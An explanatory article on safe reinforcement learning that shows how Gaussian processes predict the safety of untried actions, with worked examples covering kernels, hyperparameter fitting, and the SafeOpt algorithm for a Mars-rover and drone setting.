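# Gaussian processes for predicting the outcomes of untried actions in safe reinforcement learning

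## Why can an agent not simply try an action and see what happens?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Its applications include board games, robot control and energy storage. A bad trial can wreck a physical machine or hurt a bystander, whereas in a game it only loses a few points. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that must avoid dangerous trials while they learn. Some work in the field uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict the outcome of an untried action from the outcomes of similar ones and give a numerical estimate of the prediction's uncertainty.

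*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) simulates a Mars rover on real elevation data, with the ground divided into squares one metre across. The rover is the agent, its current square is its state, and its actions are the four moves to a neighbouring square. In the standard set-up, each move also earns a reward, a number that might stand for the scientific interest of the new square. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below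 1, makes later rewards count for less.

At first, the agent does not know which actions yield high reward. It can exploit, by taking the action that looks best on current evidence, or explore, by taking another action to learn more. It needs to do both, because an agent that only exploits may settle for the first acceptable action it finds.

Safety is measured separately from reward. The Mars Science Laboratory, the rover on which the simulation is based, can climb a slope of at most 30 degrees. It can travel 20 metres before it receives new instructions, so operators on Earth cannot veto individual steps. Turchetta and colleagues give each move a safety value, which is the height of the square the rover leaves minus the height of the square it enters. The safety function assigns these values, and the rover does not know it in advance. The lowest acceptable value is the safety threshold,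 $h$. They set $h$ for a slope of 25 degrees to leave a margin, so a one-metre move is safe if the ground rises by no more than about 47 centimetres.

### Exploration that accepts failure

The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks any action at random. If ε is 0.1 and the rover is next to a bank that is too steep, it drives at the bank with a probability of at least 0.025 per step. Over a hundred steps in such places, the chance that it tries at least once is about 92 per cent.

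Optimism about unknown actions makes exploration more efficient but no safer. The R-max algorithm treats unexplored actions as if they were excellent, so the agent seeks out what it knows least about. GP-UCB, which uses Gaussian processes, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted reward and picks the action with the highest sum. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) tested GP-UCB on recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries. The task was to find good settings for electrical stimulation, where bad settings are often painful, and GP-UCB fell below the safety threshold rather quickly. In the rover simulation, random exploration and uncertainty-seeking exploration without a safety rule both ended up attempting an unsafe move. The uncertainty-seeking explorer also drove across the rim of a crater on the way.

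This behavior is consistent with the algorithms' guarantees, which only concern averages. They ensure that the average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero over time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that such a guarantee allows any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average loss still approaches zero. Sometimes that is acceptable. For *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) built a drone to collide with objects, crashed it 11,500 times, and used the data to train a navigation policy that worked well, even among moving people (with self-supervised learning, not reinforcement learning). Collecting data this way would be unacceptable with a Mars rover or a patient.

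*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among the practical problems of AI safety, and says that an agent that explores by following a coherent plan over a long period could do more harm than one that explores at random. Designers can often hard-code a safeguard, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but this works only when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. The general problem is still open. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes safe exploration as a fundamental challenge that limits where people can deploy reinforcement learning agents.

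### What the agent may not know about a move

An untried action can go wrong in several ways. Its immediate safety value may be too low, as when a rover tips over on a bank that is too steep. The rover may also end up in a different state from the one it predicted, because a wheel slips on loose sand and it slides sideways. Or the action may be harmless and lead to the predicted state, but no safe path continues from there. For example, a rover can drive down into a crater by steps that all pass the slope test, then be stuck at the bottom because every way out fails it.

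The difficulties a method has to deal with depend on the problem. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the controller of a small four-rotor drone. An action there is a choice of controller parameters, and the agent may pick any parameters on any trial, so only the immediate safety value is uncertain. Turchetta and colleagues assume that a rover always arrives at the square it aimed for. But it could get stuck in a crater, so they require a safe way back from every state it visits, an idea they share with earlier work by Moldovan and Abbeel. When the agent also doesn't know where its actions lead, it needs a learned model of the dynamics, and that model's errors accumulate over successive steps.

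### Never, or seldom on average

What "safe" demands also varies. A hard constraint applies at every step: the safety value of the action taken must never fall below $h$. The more common formulation in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, which attaches a cost $c$ to undesirable events and limits the expected total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b.$$

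The difference is large in practice. If wrecking a rover has a cost of 1, costs are not discounted, and the budget $b$ is 0.1, a policy that wrecks the rover on one mission in ten satisfies the constraint exactly.

The two formulations are equivalent when the budget is zero, because costs cannot be negative and an expected total of zero therefore means that violations have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a zero budget because a positive one encodes an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk. The paper also shows how arbitrary that choice can be, since the level of violation needed for learning to progress ranged from around 17 on the hardest simulated navigation tasks to well below 1 on others. Intermediate forms also exist, including one in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that requires the total cost to stay within the budget on every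 run, with probability 1, and not just on average.

The Gaussian-process methods are designed to satisfy the hard constraint with high probability, though not with certainty. Sui and colleagues, for instance, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every action their algorithm ever takes is safe, where $\delta$ is a failure probability chosen by the designer. This is much stronger than a limit on average cost, because $\delta$ covers the whole run and not each step separately.

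### Why the evidence comes too late

The agent has to judge whether an action is safe before taking it, but its evidence about what actions do comes from taking them. Without some assumption about the safety function, it can infer nothing about untried actions from the ones it has taken. Given any finite record of actions and their safety values, and any action $a$ not in the record, there are functions that fit the record perfectly and put $a$ above the safety threshold, and others that fit it equally well and put $a$ below. More data on other actions cannot decide between them. The agent therefore cannot certify any new action as safe, and must either stay with the actions it already knew to be safe or risk taking an unsafe one.

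Sui and colleagues write that without assumptions the task is "clearly a hopeless" one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

An agent can learn about some actions without trying them, using evidence from other sources. Amodei and colleagues observe that somebody who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book instead of a tiger. Similarly, a robot can learn from simulators and expert demonstrations. These help a great deal, but Amodei and colleagues expect that some real-world exploration will always be necessary, because a simulator cannot capture every complex situation perfectly.

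### Curiosity and the cat

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes precisely how bad things get for an agent that explores without making any assumptions.

In their setting, the agent picks an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment never restarts, its rules may change over time, and it can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value attainable from its current position. This standard is lenient, since a rover stuck in a crater meets it once it does as well as any rover could at the bottom of that crater.

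The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven": no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means roughly that from some time on, the agent never again has a recurring, recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. The second outcome is called incapacitation, because a machine in the real world that lost this ability would have suffered a severe loss of capacity.

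To prove this, suppose the agent has tried some manoeuvre $n$ times and would never try it again. Another computable environment behaves identically up to this point but gives maximal reward forever after attempt $n+1$. The agent's history fits both environments equally well, so an agent that is optimal in every computable environment must try the manoeuvre again. This holds for every $n$, so the agent keeps repeating the manoeuvre as long as the opportunity recurs. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. A second theorem gives a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

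This bleak conclusion depends heavily on the phrase "every environment". An agent that rules out in advance worlds where driving off the same cliff for the thousandth time brings an enormous reward is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues mention AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. AIXI may at some point stop exploring because the risk is no longer worth it, which they find reasonable.

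Most theorists never encounter the result because they assume that every mistake is recoverable. They usually assume ergodicity, which means that under a suitable policy the agent can reach every state from every other state. Others reset the agent to its starting state at regular intervals, or judge it only by how well it does from the state its past errors have left it in. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have misled the field. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise is different, but one designed for recoverable mistakes may fail catastrophically in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

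One proposal is to leave exploration to a mentor. The agent, Mentee, maximises expected reward under its current beliefs but sometimes hands control to the mentor, and is more likely to do so when it expects to gain more information. There is a proof that the probability of deferring falls to zero over time and that Mentee's performance ends up at least matching the mentor's. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a permanent trap, and the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7 per cent of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Only the exploration is safe, however. Mentee can still generalise badly and walk into a trap while exploiting, which is an acknowledged limitation.

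An agent with a mentor must also decide when to ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in general an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They avoid this by limiting the complexity of the mentor's policy and assuming that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues later extended the approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, again using similarity between states.

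### Two assumptions that break the circle

Similarity is what the Gaussian-process methods rely on too, in their case usually without a mentor. They need two things. The first is a safe seed, at least one action or state that the designers know to be safe before learning starts; for the rover this can be a flat landing site. The other is regularity: similar actions have similar outcomes. In its plainest version regularity is a limit $L$, the Lipschitz constant, on how steeply the safety function $f$ can change. If the agent knows $f(x)$ to within an error $\epsilon$, it can certify any $x'$ at distance $d(x,x')$ for which

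$$f(x) - \epsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

Suppose for simplicity that safety depends only on the rover's position, that the safety threshold is 0, and that the safety value can change by at most 0.1 per metre. If the rover measures a value of 0.5 at its landing site, without error, it can certify everything within 5 metres as safe. If it then drives 4 metres east and measures 0.3, it can certify another 3 metres from there, 2 metres past the old boundary. With a possible error of 0.1 in each measurement, it can certify only 4 metres from the landing site instead of 5, but it still expands the safe area using only measurements from places it has already visited safely.

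The rover needs a seed of states known to be safe so that it has somewhere to take its first measurement. It also needs the regularity assumption to infer from that measurement which nearby states are safe, or it could never leave the landing site. A Gaussian process refines the regularity assumption by replacing the single worst-case slope with a prediction and an uncertainty at each point, which generally lets the agent infer more from the same data.

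Even when the assumptions are true, no safe algorithm can guarantee finding the best action overall. Sui and colleagues therefore measure their algorithm against the best action among those that an agent could ever certify by repeating this step from the seed. If a ridge too steep to climb cuts the rover off from the next plain, the rover can never explore that plain, even if it is flat.

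## How does a Gaussian process predict the outcome of an untried action?

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The agent does not know the safety function $f$, so it starts with a wide range of candidate functions, some more probable than others. Each measurement lowers the probability of the candidates that disagree with it. The candidates that remain probable have similar values near the measured actions and differ more farther away. At an untried action, their average value is the prediction and their spread is the uncertainty.

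Formally, a Gaussian process treats the value $f(x)$ at every action $x$ as a random variable, and the values at any finite set of actions have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Two functions determine it completely:

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)], \qquad k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-m(x))(f(x')-m(x'))\big].$$

The mean function $m$ gives the expected value at each action before any measurements. The kernel $k$ gives the covariance of the values at two actions, which is large when a high value at one makes a high value at the other likely. There may be infinitely many actions, but the agent only needs the values at the actions it has measured and the one it is considering. Under the Gaussian process, these values have a joint Gaussian distribution.

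The method comes from mining. Danie Krige estimated gold grades across the Witwatersrand reef in South Africa from a few boreholes, and the French mathematician Georges Matheron developed the theory in the early 1960s. Geostatisticians call the method kriging. In *Gaussian Process Regression*, Gramacy describes it as a nearly unbeatable regression tool when the relationship is fairly smooth and the noise fairly low.

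In safe learning, a Gaussian process predicts the outcome of an untried action as it would predict the value at an undrilled spot. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) uses this approach to tune a drone's controller. It models the drone's performance and each of its safety constraints, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight, so every flight adds one measurement of each. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) similarly uses a Gaussian process to estimate the safety values of states.

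### Kernels and their parameters

The kernel carries the assumption that similar actions have similar outcomes. Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, writes that the choice of kernel determines almost all of a Gaussian process's ability to generalise. The most widely used one is the squared exponential, which depends only on the distance $r$ between two actions:

$$k(r) = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

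The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation between function values fades with the distance between actions. The correlation is 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two, and about 0.01 at three, so beyond that distance a measurement is practically uninformative. If an action consists of several numbers, each can have its own length scale. The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function typically strays from its mean. The agent observes $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where the measurement error $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_n^2$, a third parameter called the noise variance.

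Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel are extremely smooth, with derivatives of every order. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, report an objection by the statistician Michael Stein, who considers this unrealistic for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn kernels instead. The two that matter most in machine learning are

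$$k_{3/2}(r) = \sigma_f^2\left(1+\frac{\sqrt3\,r}{\ell}\right)e^{-\sqrt3\,r/\ell}, \qquad k_{5/2}(r) = \sigma_f^2\left(1+\frac{\sqrt5\,r}{\ell}+\frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r/\ell}.$$

The subscript controls how smooth the functions are. Roughly, functions drawn with $k_{3/2}$ have one derivative and functions drawn with $k_{5/2}$ have two, so both can bend more abruptly than functions drawn with the squared exponential. At a distance of one length scale, $k_{3/2}$ gives a correlation of 0.48 and $k_{5/2}$ gives 0.52.

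### From measurements to a prediction

Suppose the agent has taken $n$ actions and recorded the measurements in a list $\mathbf{y}$. Take the mean function to be zero, as most authors do. (Otherwise, subtract it from the measurements first and add it back at the end.) Conditioning the Gaussian distribution on these measurements gives the posterior mean and posterior variance at any action $x$:

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$
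$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the covariances between $x$ and each measured action, and $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of covariances among the measured actions. The term $\sigma_n^2 I$ adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry of $K$ because each measurement has an independent error.

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. An action close to $x$ gets a large entry in $\mathbf{k}(x)$ and so tends to count for more. The inverse matrix corrects for redundancy: ten measurements of nearly the same action carry much less information than ten spread out, and without the correction they would count ten times over. (Computing this inverse is also the expensive step, since the work grows with the cube of $n$.)

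In the variance formula, $k(x,x)$ is the variance before any data, and the second term is the amount by which the data reduce it. The formula does not contain the measurements $\mathbf{y}$, so the posterior variance depends on where the agent has measured but not on the values it found, provided that the kernel parameters stay fixed. Far from all data, every entry of $\mathbf{k}(x)$ is close to zero, so the mean returns to the prior mean and the variance returns to $\sigma_f^2$.

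After a single observation, the standard deviation of the unknown value $f(x)$ shrinks from $\sigma_f$ to $\sigma_f\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the measurement and $f(x)$ (Garnett, 2023, *Gaussian Processes*). Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves 44 per cent of the original standard deviation, which is why an agent has to stay close to actions it has already tried.

Rasmussen and Williams tested Gaussian process predictions on a real robot arm with seven joints. The inputs were the positions, velocities and accelerations of the joints, 21 numbers in all, and the output was the torque at one joint. On a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1, the squared error was 0.011 for the Gaussian process, 0.075 for linear regression and 0.104 for a physics-based model. The physics-based model was at some disadvantage because its parameters came from a larger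 dataset. The test cases came from the same dataset as the training cases, so the result is only weak evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for actions at the edge of what the arm had done before.

### One observation, worked by hand

Let an action be a single number, such as a controller setting. Take a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, and suppose that the agent has tried action 0 and measured a safety value of 1. Then $K + \sigma_n^2 I$ is just the number 1.01, and

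$$\mu(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{1.01}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - \frac{e^{-x^2}}{1.01}.$$

At action 0.4, the covariance with the measured action is $e^{-0.08} = 0.923$. The posterior mean is $0.923/1.01 = 0.914$, and the posterior variance is $1 - 0.852/1.01 = 0.156$, so the posterior standard deviation is 0.395. Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and the confidence interval extends $\beta = 2$ standard deviations on each side of the mean. The agent certifies an action if the lower bound, $\mu(x) - 2\sigma(x)$, is at least 0.

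| Action | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Lower bound | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.100 | 0.79 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.914 | 0.395 | 0.12 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.478 | −0.08 | no |
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.797 | −0.99 | no |
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.991 | −1.85 | no |

The lower bound crosses 0 at about 0.46, so the agent certifies every action between −0.46 and 0.46. A measurement of 2 would have extended this range to 0.82 on each side, and a measurement of 0.5 would have cut it to 0.22. Changing the measurement changes only the means, so the standard deviations in the table still apply.

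If the agent now tries action 0.4 and measures 0.9, it can certify actions up to about 0.88. A Lipschitz constant allows the same outward expansion, but here the size of each step depends on the uncertainty at each action as well as on the measured values. The kernel also affects which actions the agent can certify. With the same parameters and only the first measurement, the agent could certify actions up to 0.37 under the Matérn kernel $k_{5/2}$ and up to 0.31 under $k_{3/2}$, because a rougher function can drop sooner.

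The value $\beta = 2$ is only for illustration. The resulting interval covers about 95 per cent of the probability at a single action, but a guarantee must hold for all actions and steps at once. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the posterior variance measures uncertainty only at individual points, so a valid $\beta$ must be justified separately.

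The posterior mean in this example is positive at every action, so an agent that relied on the mean alone would certify them all as safe after one measurement. An ordinary neural network with a single output has the same problem, because it returns one number for an action whether its training data include a thousand similar actions or none. Kernel ridge regression computes exactly the same mean as a Gaussian process if it uses the same kernel and its regularisation parameter is set to the noise variance. But as scikit-learn's *Gaussian Processes* guide explains, it provides only predictions, while a Gaussian process also provides confidence intervals. Neural networks can also supply an uncertainty estimate, for instance from the disagreement among several networks trained separately.

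### Uncertainty that data can remove

The posterior standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Noise remains however much the agent learns about $f$. In linear regression, a special case of a Gaussian process, the variance of a new measurement is the noise variance plus the variance due to uncertainty about the model (Andersen, 2019, *GP Course*). After the first measurement in the example, the epistemic variance at action 0 is 0.0099 and the noise variance is 0.01, so a second measurement there would have a variance of 0.0199. Further measurements there shrink only the epistemic variance, which approaches zero.

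Repeating one action eventually does little to reduce epistemic uncertainty about other actions. Suppose the agent repeats action 0 forever and the measurements average exactly 1. The standard deviation at action 0.5 falls only from 0.478 to 0.470. The lower bound there stays below 0, so the agent has to try actions closer to 0.5 to learn whether 0.5 is safe. One measurement at action 0.4 reduces the standard deviation at 0.5 to 0.12.

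The confidence interval is for $f(x)$, so it excludes the noise. This is appropriate when the noise is measurement error, which doesn't affect the actual outcome. But if the outcome itself varies from trial to trial, for instance because a gust of wind hits the drone, $f(x)$ is only the average outcome, and a particular trial can fall below the threshold even when the average is above it.

### What the kernel takes for granted

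All of these numbers depend on the kernel, and the confidence interval does not indicate when the kernel is wrong. The squared exponential and Matérn kernels assume that $f$ is continuous. A controller that works well up to some setting and then suddenly becomes unstable violates this assumption, and measurements taken below that setting do not reveal the jump.

Both kernels are also stationary, so the covariance depends only on how far apart two actions are. This implies that the function varies at the same rate everywhere. For a Mars rover, this would mean that the ground is as uneven on a plain as at the rim of a crater. A length scale that suits the plain is too long at the rim, so the rover would certify ground there as safe when its measurements do not support that.

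Surprising measurements do not widen the interval either. Suppose the agent in the example had measured 1 at action 0 and −1 at action 0.4. Under the assumed kernel, the difference between these measurements has a standard deviation of 0.42, so a difference of 2 is almost five standard deviations and strong evidence that the kernel is wrong. Yet the posterior standard deviation at action 0.8 is 0.27, the same as if the two measurements had agreed. To use this evidence, the agent has to check or refit the kernel.

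The prior mean and signal variance matter most where there are no data. In the example, the lower bound far from action 0 is close to −2. If the threshold were −2.5 instead of 0, the agent would certify every action as safe before taking any measurements. Designers therefore have to choose a prior whose lower bound is below the threshold, because otherwise the safe seed has no function.

### Fitting the parameters to data

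Designers rarely know the length scale, signal variance and noise variance in advance. The usual way to estimate them is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the measurements after averaging over all the functions that the kernel allows. Its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac12 \log\big|K+\sigma_n^2 I\big| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

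The first term rewards parameters that fit the data. The second penalises flexibility, because a kernel that allows many different patterns of data gives each of them less probability. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, calls this an automatic Occam's razor that avoids overfitting. Rasmussen and Williams illustrate it with data generated with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they fixed the length scale at 0.3, the best-fitting noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, and the fitted function followed every small wobble in the data. When they fixed it at 3, the noise rose to 0.89, which accounted for most of the variation. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values than for either alternative.

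The marginal likelihood guards against overfitting only when there is enough data. Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, points out that it can have several optima. Betancourt (2017), in *Optimizing Gaussian Processes Hyperparameters*, fitted the same sparse data from two random starting points and got noise standard deviations of 0.198 and 1.82. Both fits overfitted. When he added a penalty on short length scales, the two runs agreed, but on a signal standard deviation of about 0.0005, which describes an almost flat function. This result would be especially dangerous for a safe learner, because a tiny signal variance makes the confidence interval narrow everywhere, including where the agent has never been.

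A safe learner begins with exactly this kind of data: a few measurements from a small region around the safe seed. In the worked example, the marginal likelihood of the single measurement does not depend on the length scale at all, because $K$ contains only the variance at action 0. Suppose the agent then measures 1 again at action 0.4, and refits the length scale while keeping the other two parameters fixed. With $c$ for the covariance between the two actions, the log marginal likelihood is

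$$-\frac{1}{1.01+c} - \tfrac12\log(1.0201-c^2) - \log 2\pi.$$

This rises steadily with $c$, and $c$ rises with the length scale, so the best fit is an infinite length scale. The model then treats $f$ as a constant, the lower bound is 0.85 everywhere, and the agent certifies every action as safe. The calculation is correct, since two equal measurements are most probable if the function is flat. But if the function is not flat elsewhere, the agent may have to take an unsafe action to find out.

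Many researchers avoid this by fixing the parameters before learning starts. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists many such studies and links the practice to reports of safety violations under wrong parameters. According to *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022), designers typically have to choose the signal variance and length scale very conservatively. This caution slows exploration. With one measurement of 1, an agent that assumes a length scale of 3 certifies actions up to 1.38 away, while one that assumes 0.3 certifies actions only up to 0.14 away. If its possible settings are 0.2 apart, the more cautious agent cannot certify any new action.

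The standard set-up fits each parameter to a single value and then calculates the posterior standard deviation as if that value were known, so the result leaves out any doubt about the parameters (Broderick, 2024). Betancourt recommends averaging over all plausible parameter values instead, which usually widens the interval when data are sparse. This still requires a prior over the parameters, and measurements from a small region do little to correct a bad prior.

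## How do the predictions decide which action to try next?

The agent uses each action's confidence interval to work out which actions it may try, and then has to choose one. It can try an action that might be the best, or one whose outcome might show that more actions are safe. Bayesian optimisation is the general method of searching for the best action in a few expensive trials, using a statistical model to choose each one. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, adds the requirement that every trial be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* still calls SafeOpt's way of identifying safe actions the most popular one.

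### Picking the highest upper bound

The simplest rule ignores safety. GP-UCB, which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed, always tries the action with the highest upper bound:

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

An upper bound can be high because the predicted reward is high or because the agent knows little about the action. Trying an action with a high upper bound therefore either earns a good reward or provides data that lowers the bound. For many common kernels, choosing actions this way makes the average loss shrink to zero.

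The worked example has one measurement of 1 at action 0, a threshold of 0 and $\beta = 2$. Here the possible actions run from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and the safety value is also the reward, as in the original SafeOpt problem. GP-UCB next tries action 1.2 or −1.2, where the upper bound is highest, at 2.23. The lower bound there is −1.27, and according to the Gaussian process either action has a 29 per cent chance of being unsafe.

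One fix is to apply the same rule only to actions that the agent has certified as safe. Sui and colleagues call this Safe-UCB. It is as safe as SafeOpt, but it can get stuck. Suppose an action at the edge of the safe set has a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.6, and one in the middle has an interval from 0.8 to 0.9. Safe-UCB won't choose the edge action, because its upper bound is below the middle action's lower bound. But if much better actions lie beyond the edge, the agent can only certify them by first measuring at the edge.

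Choosing trials only for what they reveal about reward works worse when reward and safety are different functions. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) tested max-value entropy search, a rule that picks the trial expected to reveal most about the highest attainable reward. They restricted it to the safe set and ran it on 50 random problems. When one function measured both reward and safety, the rule did about as well as SafeOpt, because the edges of the safe set often looked promising for reward too. With two independent functions it did very poorly, because the edges were no longer especially promising for reward.

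### SafeOpt, line by line

SafeOpt starts with a finite list of actions, a Gaussian process prior, a Lipschitz constant $L$, a safe seed $S_0$ and a safety threshold $h$. At each step it updates the confidence intervals, sorts the actions into three overlapping sets, and tries one action.

The update first computes the usual interval $Q_t(x)$, which extends $\beta_t$ posterior standard deviations on each side of the posterior mean. It then keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for the same action:

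$$C_t(x) = C_{t-1}(x) \cap Q_t(x).$$

The starting interval is $[h, \infty)$ for actions in the seed and the whole real line for all others. The lower bound $l_t(x)$ and upper bound $u_t(x)$ are the ends of $C_t(x)$. Because of the intersection, a lower bound can never fall and an upper bound can never rise, so an action certified as safe stays certified. In the worked example, action 0.45 has an interval from 0.02 to 1.77 after the first measurement. If the agent then measured 0.2 at action 0.4, the new interval at 0.45 would be −0.06 to 0.37. If both intervals contain the true value, it must lie between 0.02 and 0.37, and the action is still safe. This conclusion depends on the older interval being right, even though the newer one is based on more data.

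The safe set contains every action that the agent can certify from some action $x$ in the previous safe set:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' : l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\}.$$

This is the Lipschitz rule for the rover, except that it uses the lower bound instead of a measured value minus its error. The Gaussian process bounds the value at $x$, and $L$ limits how far the value can fall between $x$ and $x'$. In the worked example, the lower bound at action 0 is 0.79, so an agent can certify actions up to 0.53 away if it assumes $L = 1.5$, but only up to 0.26 away if it assumes $L = 3$.

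An expander is an action in the safe set $S_t$ that would let the agent certify at least one action outside the set as safe if the expander's true value equaled its upper bound. Formally, $x \in S_t$ is an expander if at least one action $x'$ outside $S_t$ satisfies $u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. This optimism does not compromise safety because it only affects which safe action the agent tries, and the agent still uses the lower bound to decide what is safe.

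The potential maximisers are the safe actions that could still be the best one in the safe set:

$$M_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} l_t(x')\}.$$

If some action is worth at least 0.79, an action with an interval from 0.2 to 0.7 cannot be the best, and the agent needs to measure it again only if it is an expander.

Finally, SafeOpt tries whichever expander or potential maximiser has the widest interval, $w_t(x) = u_t(x) - l_t(x)$. It does not explicitly weight expanding the safe set against finding the best action in it, because both proceed by reducing uncertainty. The agent can stop when the widest of these intervals is narrower than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$. At any point, its best guess at the best action is the one with the highest lower bound.

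Newer methods still use this scheme. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses the same intersected intervals and tries the most uncertain candidate. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) builds on the same three sets.

### Certifying by the lower bound alone

The Lipschitz constant is hard to choose, and the kernel already contains an assumption about how quickly the function varies. Sui and colleagues therefore describe a variant that also certifies as safe any action whose own lower bound is at least $h$, and they note that in practice an agent can drop the Lipschitz rule. The worked example uses this version.

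Berkenkamp and colleagues use this approach for their drone and prove that it keeps the safety guarantee, but they lose the proof that the agent eventually explores everything it safely could. Finding the expanders also takes more computation. For each candidate, the agent has to assume a measurement equal to the upper bound, recompute the Gaussian process, and check whether any new action would qualify as safe.

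After the first measurement in the worked example, five actions pass the test:

| Action | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Potential maximiser? | Expander? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 0.40 | yes | no |
| −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.53 | 1.41 | 0.88 | yes | yes |
| −0.4 and 0.4 | 0.12 | 1.70 | 1.58 | yes | yes |

Action 0 is not an expander, because even a second measurement of 1.19 there would not certify action 0.6. But a measurement of 1.70 at action 0.4 would certify every action up to about 1.5. The widest intervals are at −0.4 and 0.4, so SafeOpt tries one of them, say 0.4.

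The agent measures 0.9 there, which is close to the prediction of 0.914 and far below the optimistic value of 1.70. At action 0.8, the posterior mean is now 0.697 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.271. This raises the lower bound from −0.66 to 0.16, so the agent can now certify that action. The certified limit moves from about 0.46 to about 0.88 on the positive side and from −0.46 to −0.62 on the negative side. The negative limit moves even though the agent has measured nothing there, because the two measurements also give information about the slope at action 0.

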